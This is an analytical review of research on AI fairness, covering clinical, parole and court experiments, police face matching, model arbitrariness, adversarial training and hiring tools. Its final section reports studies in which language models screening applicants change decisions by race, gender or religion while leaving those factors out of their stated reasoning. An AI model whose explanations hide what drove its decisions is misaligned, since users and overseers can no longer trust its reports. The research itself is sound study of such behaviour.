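Participants in these two studies were members of the public, and experts might be harder to mislead. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients they also received advice from an AI model, which came with heat maps for about half of the clinicians.

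The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. Advice from a normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also made some models systematically biased, such as one that treated an age of 80 or over as a sign of pneumonia. Advice from these models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them.

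The heat maps may have reduced the harm slightly, but the difference of about two points could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who saw biased advice with heat maps still did much worse than clinicians who got no advice, so the explanations were not an effective safeguard even for people with medical training.

The experiment measured wrong diagnoses rather than unequal treatment, so it does not show how much the biased advice would have widened gaps between groups of patients. But a model that diagnoses pneumonia based on a patient's age makes its mistakes about older patients, and a clinician who accepts its advice repeats them.

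### Charts that show the AI's bias

Ordinary explanations leave people to work out whether an AI system is biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried telling them directly. They asked 48 people without legal training to decide whether to grant parole to a series of offenders. Half the participants were Black and half were white, with equal numbers of men and women.

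The offenders' profiles came from the COMPAS records, but the researchers copied each criminal history across race and sex so that every group had the same histories and the same rate of reoffending. Differences between the groups therefore could not explain any variation in a participant's accuracy by race. The researchers also added a photograph to each profile to make the task more realistic.

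Every participant made decisions under three conditions, in varying order: 8 alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with AI advice and a chart. The chart showed the size and direction of the AI's racial bias and how much each input contributed to that bias.

Daish and colleagues calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white offenders, and between male and female offenders. They ignored the direction of each difference so that opposite biases would not cancel out in the average. The differences were much smaller with the charts than without, and the researchers concluded that the charts made people fairer.

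The different numbers of decisions undermine this conclusion. In the first condition, each participant judged only four Black and four white offenders. Someone who gets three of the four white cases and two of the four Black cases right has a gap of 25 percentage points because of a single case. Even an unbiased person will usually have a gap in such a small sample. The calculation ignores which group a gap favors, so these chance gaps don't average out to zero.

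The expected size of such a gap is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases per group, so quadrupling the number of cases halves the gap. Participants were right about 60% of the time in every condition. The table compares the reported gaps with those that unbiased people with 60% accuracy would produce by chance if their decisions were independent.

| Condition | Decisions | Gap expected without bias | Reported gap by sex | Reported gap by race |
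|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.7 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| AI advice | 16 | 19.2 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| AI advice and charts | 32 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Chance could explain the whole pattern. All the reported gaps are slightly smaller than would be expected from unbiased people, so they do not show that participants were biased at the start, let alone that the charts reduced bias. The expected gap is approximate. It would be a little smaller if, for example, people judged non-reoffenders more accurately than reoffenders, because each group contained equal numbers of both.

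The other measures have the same weakness. The gap between the shares of Black and white non-reoffenders whom participants refused parole fell from 39.6 points in the first condition to 19.8 in the second and 17.0 in the third. But in the first condition each participant saw only two Black and two white non-reoffenders. If people wrongly refused 40% of non-reoffenders regardless of race, chance alone would produce expected gaps of about 36, 27 and 19 points in the three conditions.

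Before the experiment, Daish and colleagues checked for this problem in a simulation with synthetic data, and they report that the variability due to the different numbers of decisions was not significant. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, since the expected gap is about twice as large for 8 decisions as for 32. Varying the order of the conditions does not fix the problem either, because the condition with charts always had the most decisions. A better comparison would use the same number of decisions from each condition, for instance by drawing eight at random.

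Chance would also explain two otherwise puzzling results. The gap between men and women shrank as much as the racial gap, although the charts showed only racial bias. And both gaps shrank even though neither the advice nor the charts contained useful information. The researchers had balanced the advice to be right half the time and generated the charts with random numbers. They write that it remains unclear why people became fairer. If most of the reduction came from counting more decisions, people may not have become fairer.

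The study reports one apparent gain in judgement. The average share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 53% with advice and 63% with charts. However, the 45% figure is strange. Half of the offenders reoffended, so if participants were right 60% of the time overall, they must have made more correct refusals than wrong ones. The average could then be below 50% only if participants who refused few people had lower scores. This would happen if, for example, the calculation gave a score of zero to people who refused nobody. Refusing nobody is more likely with eight decisions than with 32.

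Participants also rated the system as less usable with charts, giving it an average usability score of 65.2 out of 100, compared with 72.8 with advice alone. They identified the direction of the AI's bias correctly only 60% of the time. Showing people a system's bias directly is still a reasonable idea, and Goyal and colleagues found some benefit from disclosure, but the parole experiment provides little evidence for or against the idea.

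### Feeling that a decision is fair

People can also feel that a system is fair without making or receiving fairer decisions. Participants in the biography experiment gave the model with job-related words an average fairness rating of 3.53 out of 5 and the model with gendered words 2.54. Both models gave the same advice, including the same stereotyped mistakes. The ratings therefore reflected which words people saw rather than how the models treated women and men.

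Schoeffer and colleagues found that people who gave the lowest of these ratings rejected 52% of the advice, while those who gave the highest rejected 31%. But people who gave low ratings were no better at choosing which advice to reject. A low rating can therefore lead people to scrutinise advice more, but a high rating is not evidence that they should accept it.

Ratings also depend on what people believe about the cause of an inequality. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, surveyed 85 people, most of whom had some knowledge of machine learning, about imaginary systems for detecting cancer. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A was right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on Race B was right 78% of the time. Participants then rated the fairness of three systems trained on both groups:

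- a system that was right 88% of the time for both races
- a system that was right 83% of the time for both
- a system that was right 88% of the time for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When the separate models were equally accurate, or when participants had no information about them, people preferred systems that were equally accurate for both races. When the separate models differed in accuracy, people gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the difference. They rated it significantly higher than the system that gave both races the average accuracy. Its lead over the first system was less certain, but any lead is surprising because the first system would have helped patients of Race B without making patients of Race A worse off.

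Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models as a reference point and saw the difference between them as legitimate, perhaps because cancer was harder to detect in one group. Participants were less inclined to favour the unequal system when the race with better results also had more training data, which suggested another cause for the difference. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded many others for inconsistent or hurried answers. The results therefore may not represent even technically trained people well.

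The result suggests how an institution could make an inequality more acceptable to people without reducing it. A hospital could truthfully report that separate models had shown the same difference between races. Patients might then accept the difference as natural, although it could equally come from poor images or unreliable diagnoses in one group's records.

New information can also change people's views in a disadvantaged group's favour. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people who disliked the use of race or gender as inputs changed their minds after learning that leaving them out could harm marginalised groups. They had first reacted to the inputs themselves, and learning their effects gave them a better basis for judgement.

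### Explanations and the willingness to appeal

People affected by a decision can correct it only if they challenge it. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment on this by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none.

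On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The average intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

Explanations made people feel that the court respected them, and in the researchers' analysis this feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This fits an older finding about courts in general. In an experiment by Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), people who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest the ruling than people who experienced an unfair one. The effect was weaker, and not statistically significant, among those who attributed the outcome of their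 case more strongly to external causes.

The AI experiment's results are averages of what people said they would do in an imagined case. Someone who had actually lost a home or custody of a child might react differently, and the cost of a lawyer would affect the decision to appeal. Even with explanations, the average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Still, a similar change in real courts would be large enough to matter.

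### When acceptance is deserved

Fewer appeals are not necessarily a bad result, because appeals take time and money, and a person who lost fairly may be better off knowing why than pursuing a hopeless case. Explaining a decision also shows respect for people's ability to understand and answer the reasons for it. They may be entitled to that respect even if it never changes an outcome.

Whether greater acceptance is deserved depends partly on which appeals people stop making. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and the courts correct every wrong ruling that is appealed. If 40% of people appeal, whether their ruling was wrong or correct, the courts correct 40 mistakes and hear 360 appeals against correct rulings. If explanations make everyone more trusting and the rate falls to 30% in both groups, the courts hear 100 fewer appeals, but ten more people have to live with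 a wrong ruling.

A more informative explanation could instead help people recognise whether their case was sound. If 60% of the people who had wrongly lost their cases appealed, and only 25% of the others did, the courts would correct 60 mistakes and hear 225 other appeals. There would be fewer appeals than before, and the outcomes would be more just. Appeals fall in both examples, so a fall alone doesn't show whether an explanation informs people or merely reassures them.

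The Dublin experiment reports how explanations affected people's intention to appeal against an unfavourable ruling, but not whether the effect differed between correct and mistaken rulings. A further experiment could give some participants a ruling with a mistake they could find by reading the explanation carefully. If explanations lowered the intention to appeal just as much in those cases, the extra trust would make bad decisions less likely to be corrected.

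Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019) in which people trusted an AI system about as much when its explanations contained no information about it as when they were real. If people can trust a system because of an empty explanation, their satisfaction is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. A court or company that judged explanations by how few complaints followed would have an incentive to choose soothing ones.

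The EU Court of Justice set a more demanding standard in the Austrian credit-score case, requiring an explanation that lets people challenge the decision as well as understand it. Such an explanation has to be accurate and include the facts a person could dispute. An applicant who learns that the AI used the wrong income can send in a payslip, but one who learns only that her university counted against her may not realize that the AI penalized applicants from women's colleges.

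## Tests of whether dependable models treat groups fairly

People often accept mistakes in AI advice, so it matters whom those mistakes affect. A more reliable system makes fewer or more predictable mistakes, but tests show that this improvement can leave gaps between groups unchanged or widen them. The strongest evidence that reliability helps fairness comes from research on consistency. Many decisions are close to arbitrary, and much of the bias that researchers find in single models disappears when they account for that arbitrariness.

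### Averages that hide a weak group

A system that is wrong about 1% of people could be wrong about 20% of a group that makes up 5% of the population, if all its errors fall on that group. In general, a group's error rate can be as high as the overall error rate divided by the group's share of the population.

British police have used face-matching software whose error rates differ between ethnic groups. It compares photographs of suspects with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office. The tests measured the false positive rate, which is the share of searches that return a match when the person is not in the database. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that, at a lower setting of the software, this rate was 0.04% for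 white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

The table applies these rates to 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database, with an invented ethnic mix.

| | Searches | False positive rate | Wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,000 | 0.04% | 3.6 |
| Asian | 500 | 4.0% | 20 |
| Black | 500 | 5.5% | 27.5 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 0.51% | 51.1 |

The software would avoid a wrong match in 99.5% of these searches, but 93% of the wrong matches would come from the 10% of searches that involved Asian or Black people.

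In the lending example, different default rates made a gap in false positive rates between the groups unavoidable. The police software's gap was more avoidable. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on a replacement algorithm reports that the algorithm has settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between demographic groups. Better engineering can therefore sometimes improve accuracy and fairness together.

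Police must also be willing to use the fairer system. UK forces successfully lobbied to use software known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, as Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. A UK parliamentary committee later asked the government whether forces outside a pilot were still using the old algorithm. In November 2026, police inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead that needs further enquiries before an arrest.

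### Decisions that change when a model is retrained

A trained model usually gives the same answer to the same case, which can hide how easily that answer could have been different. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models by the same method on different random samples of the COMPAS records. All 100 predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split evenly on another, whose prediction would depend on which model a court happened to use.

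Cooper and colleagues measured this with self-consistency, the chance that two of the retrained models agree about a person:

SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

Here B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers of models that give each answer. With 101 models, self-consistency is 1 when they all agree and 0.495 when they split 51–50. It is 0.76 for an 87–14 split and 0.74 for an 86–15 split, so a threshold of 0.75 requires at least 87 models to agree.

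When the researchers trained 101 random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of defendants, the models split almost evenly. Arbitrary predictions were about equally common in both racial groups. On the Adult census data, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

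The researchers then built a system that gives the majority answer if self-consistency is at least 0.75 and otherwise abstains, leaving the case to some other process. In a second version, each of the 101 voters is a majority vote of many models. These voters agree more often, so the system abstains less, but it makes more mistakes.

The table shows the error rates for two groups in each dataset, with the gap in percentage points in brackets. The error rates are false negative rates for the Adult and mortgage data and false positive rates for COMPAS. The rates for the abstaining systems cover only the people they made predictions for.

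| Data and groups | Single models, on average | Abstaining system | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: men, women | 11.6%, 5.3% (6.3) | 7.6%, 3.5% (4.1) | 10.7%, 4.9% (5.8) |
| New York mortgages: Hispanic, other | 10.1%, 9.4% (0.7) | 3.3%, 2.2% (1.1) | 8.0%, 5.8% (2.2) |
| COMPAS: non-white, white | 14.7%, 12.6% (2.1) | 11.4%, 8.4% (3.0) | 12.9%, 11.1% (1.8) |

Cooper and colleagues report that error rates were close to equal between groups in almost all their tasks, without any method designed to make models fair. Abstaining reduced errors for both groups in all three datasets but clearly narrowed the gap only in the Adult data. In the mortgage data, the error rate for Hispanic applicants rose from 1.07 to 1.5 times the rate for other applicants.

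The small gaps in the first column of figures are at least as important. Individual models often had very different error rates for the two groups, but these differences mostly cancelled out across the retrained models. A study that tests only a few models may therefore report a bias that would shrink or reverse with another sample of the same records, which is a serious problem for fairness research. The cancelling out doesn't help a defendant if the court uses one of the biased models. A system that combines many models gives the court predictions closer to the average.

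### Where consistency stops helping

Self-consistency does not depend on whether an answer is right. If every retrained model refused everyone in group B, self-consistency for that group would be perfect. Models can also agree because they all learned the same distortion from the records, such as the lender's double standard about which borrowers to send to collectors.

Abstaining leaves difficult cases for someone else to decide. With random forests on the COMPAS data, the system would abstain for almost half of all defendants. On the Adult data, it abstained more often for men. Cooper and colleagues rarely saw such unequal abstention, and they argue that it may be better than predicting badly for one group. The models would have been wrong about close to 40% of the Adult cases on which the system abstained, compared with 8% of the others. The fairness of the whole process therefore depends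 heavily on how people decide the cases left to them.

The COMPAS result also does not show that the commercial score ProPublica criticised was fair, because Cooper and colleagues trained new models on the same defendants' records and compared white defendants with everyone else.

Combining models can widen the gap between groups. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, averaged the outputs of ten neural networks without letting them abstain. In judging from photographs whether people were at least 40, averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. It also widened the gap between men and women by 2.2 points in the rate of positive predictions and by 1.7 points in the true positive rate. Across 15 combinations of task and group, the largest effects made the predictions less fair, though some smaller ones made them fairer. On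 chest X-rays, averaging made little difference to fairness.

The likely cause is that the networks disagreed more about some groups than others. Averaging ten networks cancels many of their mistakes about a group when the mistakes differ, but none when they all make the same ones. The group the networks disagree about more therefore gains more, and in these tests it was often the group that already had the advantage. Schweighofer and colleagues found that adjusting the cutoffs by group removed much of the unfairness and kept the gain in accuracy.

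### Training against small changes to the input

To make a model robust, developers often use adversarial training, which repeatedly looks for the small change to an input that most increases the model's error and then trains the model on the altered example:

minimise over f the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)]

Here f is the model, x the input, y the right answer, L the loss, δ the change and ε the largest change allowed.

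Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that adversarial training helps some classes of image much more than others. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with the same number of images in each class. An ordinary network misclassified 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of cars. After adversarial training, these rates rose to 34.8% and 6.1%. On attacked images, the ordinary network was wrong every time, while the adversarially trained network misclassified 82.7% of cats and 34.3% of cars. The training therefore reduced accuracy on normal images more for cats than for cars, and gave cats less protection against attacks.

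Xu and colleagues proved that something similar happens in a simple case where one class is more spread out than the other. Suppose a classifier separates two equally common classes using one measurement, which follows a bell curve in each class. The easy class has an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The best cutoff is −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class.

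If an attacker can move any measurement by 1 towards the other class, the classifier has to separate classes whose averages are, in the worst case, −1 and 1. This moves the best cutoff into the more spread-out class, to 0.24. On normal data, that cutoff misclassifies 1.3% of the easy class and 18.9% of the hard class.

To narrow the gaps between classes, Xu and colleagues gave the worst classes more weight in training and trained the model against larger changes to images in those classes. Together these methods lowered the error rate for the worst class under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%, while the average error on normal images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also reports gaps between classes across many kinds of models and datasets, and found that reweighting reduced overall accuracy or robustness.

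Researchers have since proposed many refinements, including attacks whose strength varies by class and training that concentrates on the worst class, but the problem persists. *FERD* (2025) describes large gaps between classes as an inevitable result of making models more robust. *GF-Score* (2026) measures these gaps in a finished model without attacking or retraining it. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes how improving fairness can also make a model less robust. Giving an underrepresented group more influence during training can leave its members closer to the model's decision boundary, where a small change is more likely to flip the answer.

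Results for cats and cars may not apply to social groups, and a robust model may treat men and women at least as equally as an ordinary one does. Rivas and Frank (2026) tested this in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, using the Adult data without sex as an input. They attacked the models by making small changes to numerical inputs such as age and working hours. They also trained a version with a fairness limit, which kept the gap between men's and women's average predicted probabilities of a high income to about 12 percentage points during training.

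The table gives the results for a small neural network in percentage points. Positive numbers mean a higher rate for men.

| Training | Gap in predicted high incomes | Same gap under attack | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6 | 24.2 | 8.0 |
| Robust | 18.3 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| Robust with fairness limit | 10.0 | 9.6 | −8.7 |

Robust training prevented most of the extra inequality that the attack caused, but it barely changed the gap that existed before the attack. The first result fits the argument in *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) that training against attacks on accuracy also protects fairness.

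The fairness limit roughly halved that gap but reversed the gap in true positive rates. Among people who had high incomes, the model had identified men more often, and it now identified women more often. The first gap narrowed mostly because the model predicted high incomes for fewer men (6.4 points fewer) rather than for more women (1.8 points more). If the prediction decided who got a loan, the limit would mainly have taken loans away from men. Rivas and Frank repeated each test only three times, and the gap in true positive rates varied by about five points between runs, so its exact size is uncertain.

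### A hiring tool that passes in aggregate

Many employers buy screening tools from the same few companies. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied one of these companies, pymetrics, in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Their records, from December 2018 to December 2022, cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scores applicants between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. Employers typically reject the others without human review.

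The researchers used the American "four-fifths" rule, under which a tool has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.90 (52.5/58.3), so the tool passes.

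It often failed when the researchers examined each position separately, as American guidelines require.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Group members who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

These figures account for the failures expected by chance when testing hundreds of positions. Without that correction, 17.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. If the affected groups had been recommended as often as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have passed the screening.

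An average can hide such differences because they offset each other. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of Black and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. If half of each group applies for each type of job, the tool recommends 50% of both groups overall, but it recommends Black applicants for finance jobs at only 0.67 times the rate of white applicants. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, described roughly this pattern to Dunham (2026) in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but its official example appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

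Adverse impact appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers confirmed that it had done so in training for seven of them. A model can apparently pass a bias test in training and still have an adverse impact on actual applicants. But adverse impact alone does not prove illegal discrimination, and the study could not establish whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Most applicants did not report their race, so the study may have missed other affected positions.

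### The same refusal from many employers

Consistency is normally an advantage, but when many employers use the same model, it can repeat one mistake at all of them. If five employers used separate models that each wrongly rejected 20% of qualified applicants, and the models' mistakes were independent, all five would reject only about 0.03% of qualified applicants (0.2⁵). If they shared one such model, the figure would be 20%. The total number of wrong rejections would be the same on average, but the same people would receive all of them.

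Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that pymetrics had used for more than one company. Few people applied to several employers that used the same model, but even different models often gave an applicant the same result, partly because pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the overall rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Some of these applicants may have chosen more selective positions, but the researchers adjusted for each position's rejection rate and still found more repeated rejections than chance would produce. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected every time.

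For comparison, the researchers analysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections there were about as common as they would be if the companies decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess may be specific to having one company assess everyone. However, the experiment's designers had made the applications similarly appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers that didn't share a tool would tend to reject some of the same people.

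The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant received recommendations from at least 52 of them. But people do not apply for every kind of job, so the researchers also limited each person to models they might plausibly have encountered. A person then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

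The study had no separate measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. Some of the applicants every model rejected may have been unsuitable for all the positions they chose, and others may have been good candidates whose way of playing the games counted against them each time.

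## Language models that screen applicants

Companies increasingly use large language models to screen job applicants. The game-based hiring models that Bommasani and colleagues studied produced only a score, but a language model can write out its reasons before it decides. A recruiter can read these reasons to check for prejudice, though in tests so far they have seldom revealed that race or gender changed a decision. Someone with access to the model's activations can also look for the pattern that tracks race or gender and neutralise it. In tests, this has removed most of the measured bias in some models, but several similar methods worked poorly outside the situation they were built for.

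### Reasons that leave out race and gender

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, first demonstrated that a chain of thought can omit a factor that influenced the model's answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that this also happens when models screen job applicants. They took real CVs of IT workers and changed the names so that the same CV seemed to come from a Black or white, male or female applicant. They asked several models whether to interview the person. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings.

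These instructions worked with a bare prompt, and interview rates were almost equal. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. After these changes, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

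An obvious suspect was the language about diversity in Meta's description of itself, but the gap was about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted it. The gap was also hard to predict. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points if they answered yes or no immediately. The gap vanished when they reasoned first, then came back when the prompt also demanded the top 10%. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone in that last test, so an older Claude model took its place.)

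Karvonen and Marks found no case in which a model's reasoning cited race or gender as a reason for its decision. They searched the reasoning for words about race and gender and also used GPT-4o to review it. They looked most closely at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations cited either factor.

Removing names from the CVs would not have solved the problem. When the researchers added an alumni group to anonymous CVs, models favoured applicants linked to two historically Black institutions, Howard University and Morehouse College, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

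### Searching for factors that nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test. One language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might sway a decision. For each feature, another model rewrites each application in two versions that differ in that feature. The model under test then reasons about both versions and decides. The researchers applied this method to seven models and three tasks (job interviews, loans and university admissions), with 1,336 to 2,500 applications per task.

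Models answer with some randomness, so a few decisions flip between the two versions by chance. Chance flips should go in both directions equally often. If D₊ is the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the feature, D₋ the number in which it accepts only the other version, and n the number of pairs, the effect is

(D₊ − D₋) / n

Arcuschin and colleagues count a feature as a hidden bias if the imbalance is too large to be chance and the model cites the feature as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped decisions. Merely repeating a detail from the application does not count as citing it. These are some of the hidden biases they found:

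| Model and task | Feature favoured | Effect (points) | Cited in flipped decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal writing | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, interviews | Knowledge of Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |

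Some of these preferences may be defensible. An employer might have a good reason to want Spanish speakers, although the job in this test did not require Spanish.

One pair of loan applications shows why such effects are hard to spot. Both were for a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 refused the loan, and its explanation cited possible fraud and an income inconsistent with his job. When the application described him as African American, the model approved the loan and cited his strong income. Each explanation would seem reasonable on its own, because the income is both high and unusual for a janitor. A reader would have to compare the two decisions to see that the model treated the same income differently.

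The low citation rates somewhat exaggerate how much the models leave out, because some decisions flip by chance and have no hidden cause to report. In the religion test, the size and statistical significance of the effect imply that about 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, roughly 221 in favour of the minority religion and 129 against it. If the 129 were due to chance, and chance produced as many flips in the other direction, religion changed only about 92 decisions. The model cited religion in about 43 flipped decisions (12.4% of 350). Even if all 43 were among the 92, more than half of the decisions that religion changed would not mention it. For ethnicity, the same calculation gives a citation rate of about 3% at most, so chance flips do not explain the low rate.

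The search also has gaps, since it can find only features that the first model suggests. When Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret biases, the method detected 85% of them.

### What readers can learn from the reasons

The models did disclose many of the factors they weighed. Most cells in Arcuschin and colleagues' results show no hidden effect, and in 83% of those cells the model had cited the factor. The figure combines two situations. In 47% of the cells, the model cited the factor so often in its ordinary reasoning that the researchers dropped it without testing whether it changed any decisions. In another 36%, the model cited it in more than 30% of the flipped decisions. Only 17% were factors with no significant effect. (The percentages cover every factor that the researchers tried on six of the models, including many that their main tables leave out.)

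An empty cell is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a factor. Many of the factors were ordinary ones, such as seniority and years of experience, and nobody knows how many of the untested 47% affected decisions, so the figures don't mean that models mention 83% of their biases. A recruiter learns something useful from finding a bad reason in a chain of thought, but very little from finding no mention of race or gender.

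Models can also cite an influential factor in one task and leave it out in another. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 percentage points, and the model cited it in 79% of its explanations. In the loan task, the models that favoured good English hardly ever cited it. It is normal to mention language skills when assessing a job applicant, but a lender would struggle to justify basing a loan on them.

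A model can also be open about a factor and still treat people unfairly. In university admissions, GPT-4.1 favoured applicants who seemed to belong to a racial minority by 2.6 points, but cited race in only 6% of its ordinary explanations. Grok 4.1 Fast cited race in 67.5%, for instance by guessing from a first name that an applicant "adds diversity value". A university that disapproved could detect this reasoning more easily in Grok, but it would still have to change the decisions. In loan applications, Grok often mentioned an applicant's background and then dismissed it as irrelevant, and the automatic check sometimes wrongly counted these mentions as reasons.

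Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, and some people hoped this would make the reasoning more honest. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research by Chua and Evans in which such models acknowledged a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for ordinary models. The improvement did not extend to acknowledging the influence of applicants' traits. On the loan task, a reasoning model and an ordinary model built from the same base each had three hidden biases, and they cited almost the same share of the factors that had a significant effect (97.0% and 97.2%).

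Asking a model to explain its decisions can also change them. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found that requiring explanations made older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate but did not reliably reduce gender bias. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with CVs from Singapore, and their results suggest that asking for explanations may even amplify bias.

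### Whom the models favour

Every gender bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. This surprised researchers who had expected models to copy the prejudices in their training text. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited fourteen models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, using 24,024 pairs of applications per model. They report that the direction of bias reversed between model generations. Only one model favoured white-sounding names, and it also favoured male names.

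Alignment training, which adapts a raw text predictor to human norms and preferences to make it a helpful assistant, appears to cause much of the difference in how models treat applicants by race, gender and disability. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after this training, as part of a study of 29 models and 177 occupations. The advantage for women grew from under 3% to over 13%, and the advantage for Black candidates from about 2% to about 10%. The penalty for disabled candidates grew from about 3% to about 8%.

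The same training made the models far better at screening in other respects. Before it, they gave almost no weight to candidates' qualifications, and afterwards they gave them three to five times as much. Developers intended the training to instil human values, and it made the models usable for hiring, but it also made them more sensitive to race, gender and disability.

Wang and colleagues could inspect the training data for one family of models, Olmo 3, because the developers had published it. Material advocating equal standing for disabled people was 34% less common than similar material about gender and 40% less common than similar material about race. Alignment shifted the model's activations for disability towards rejection in the later layers, but shifted those for gender and race towards hiring. These findings give the developers something specific to try changing, though they don't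 prove that the shortage of material caused the penalty.

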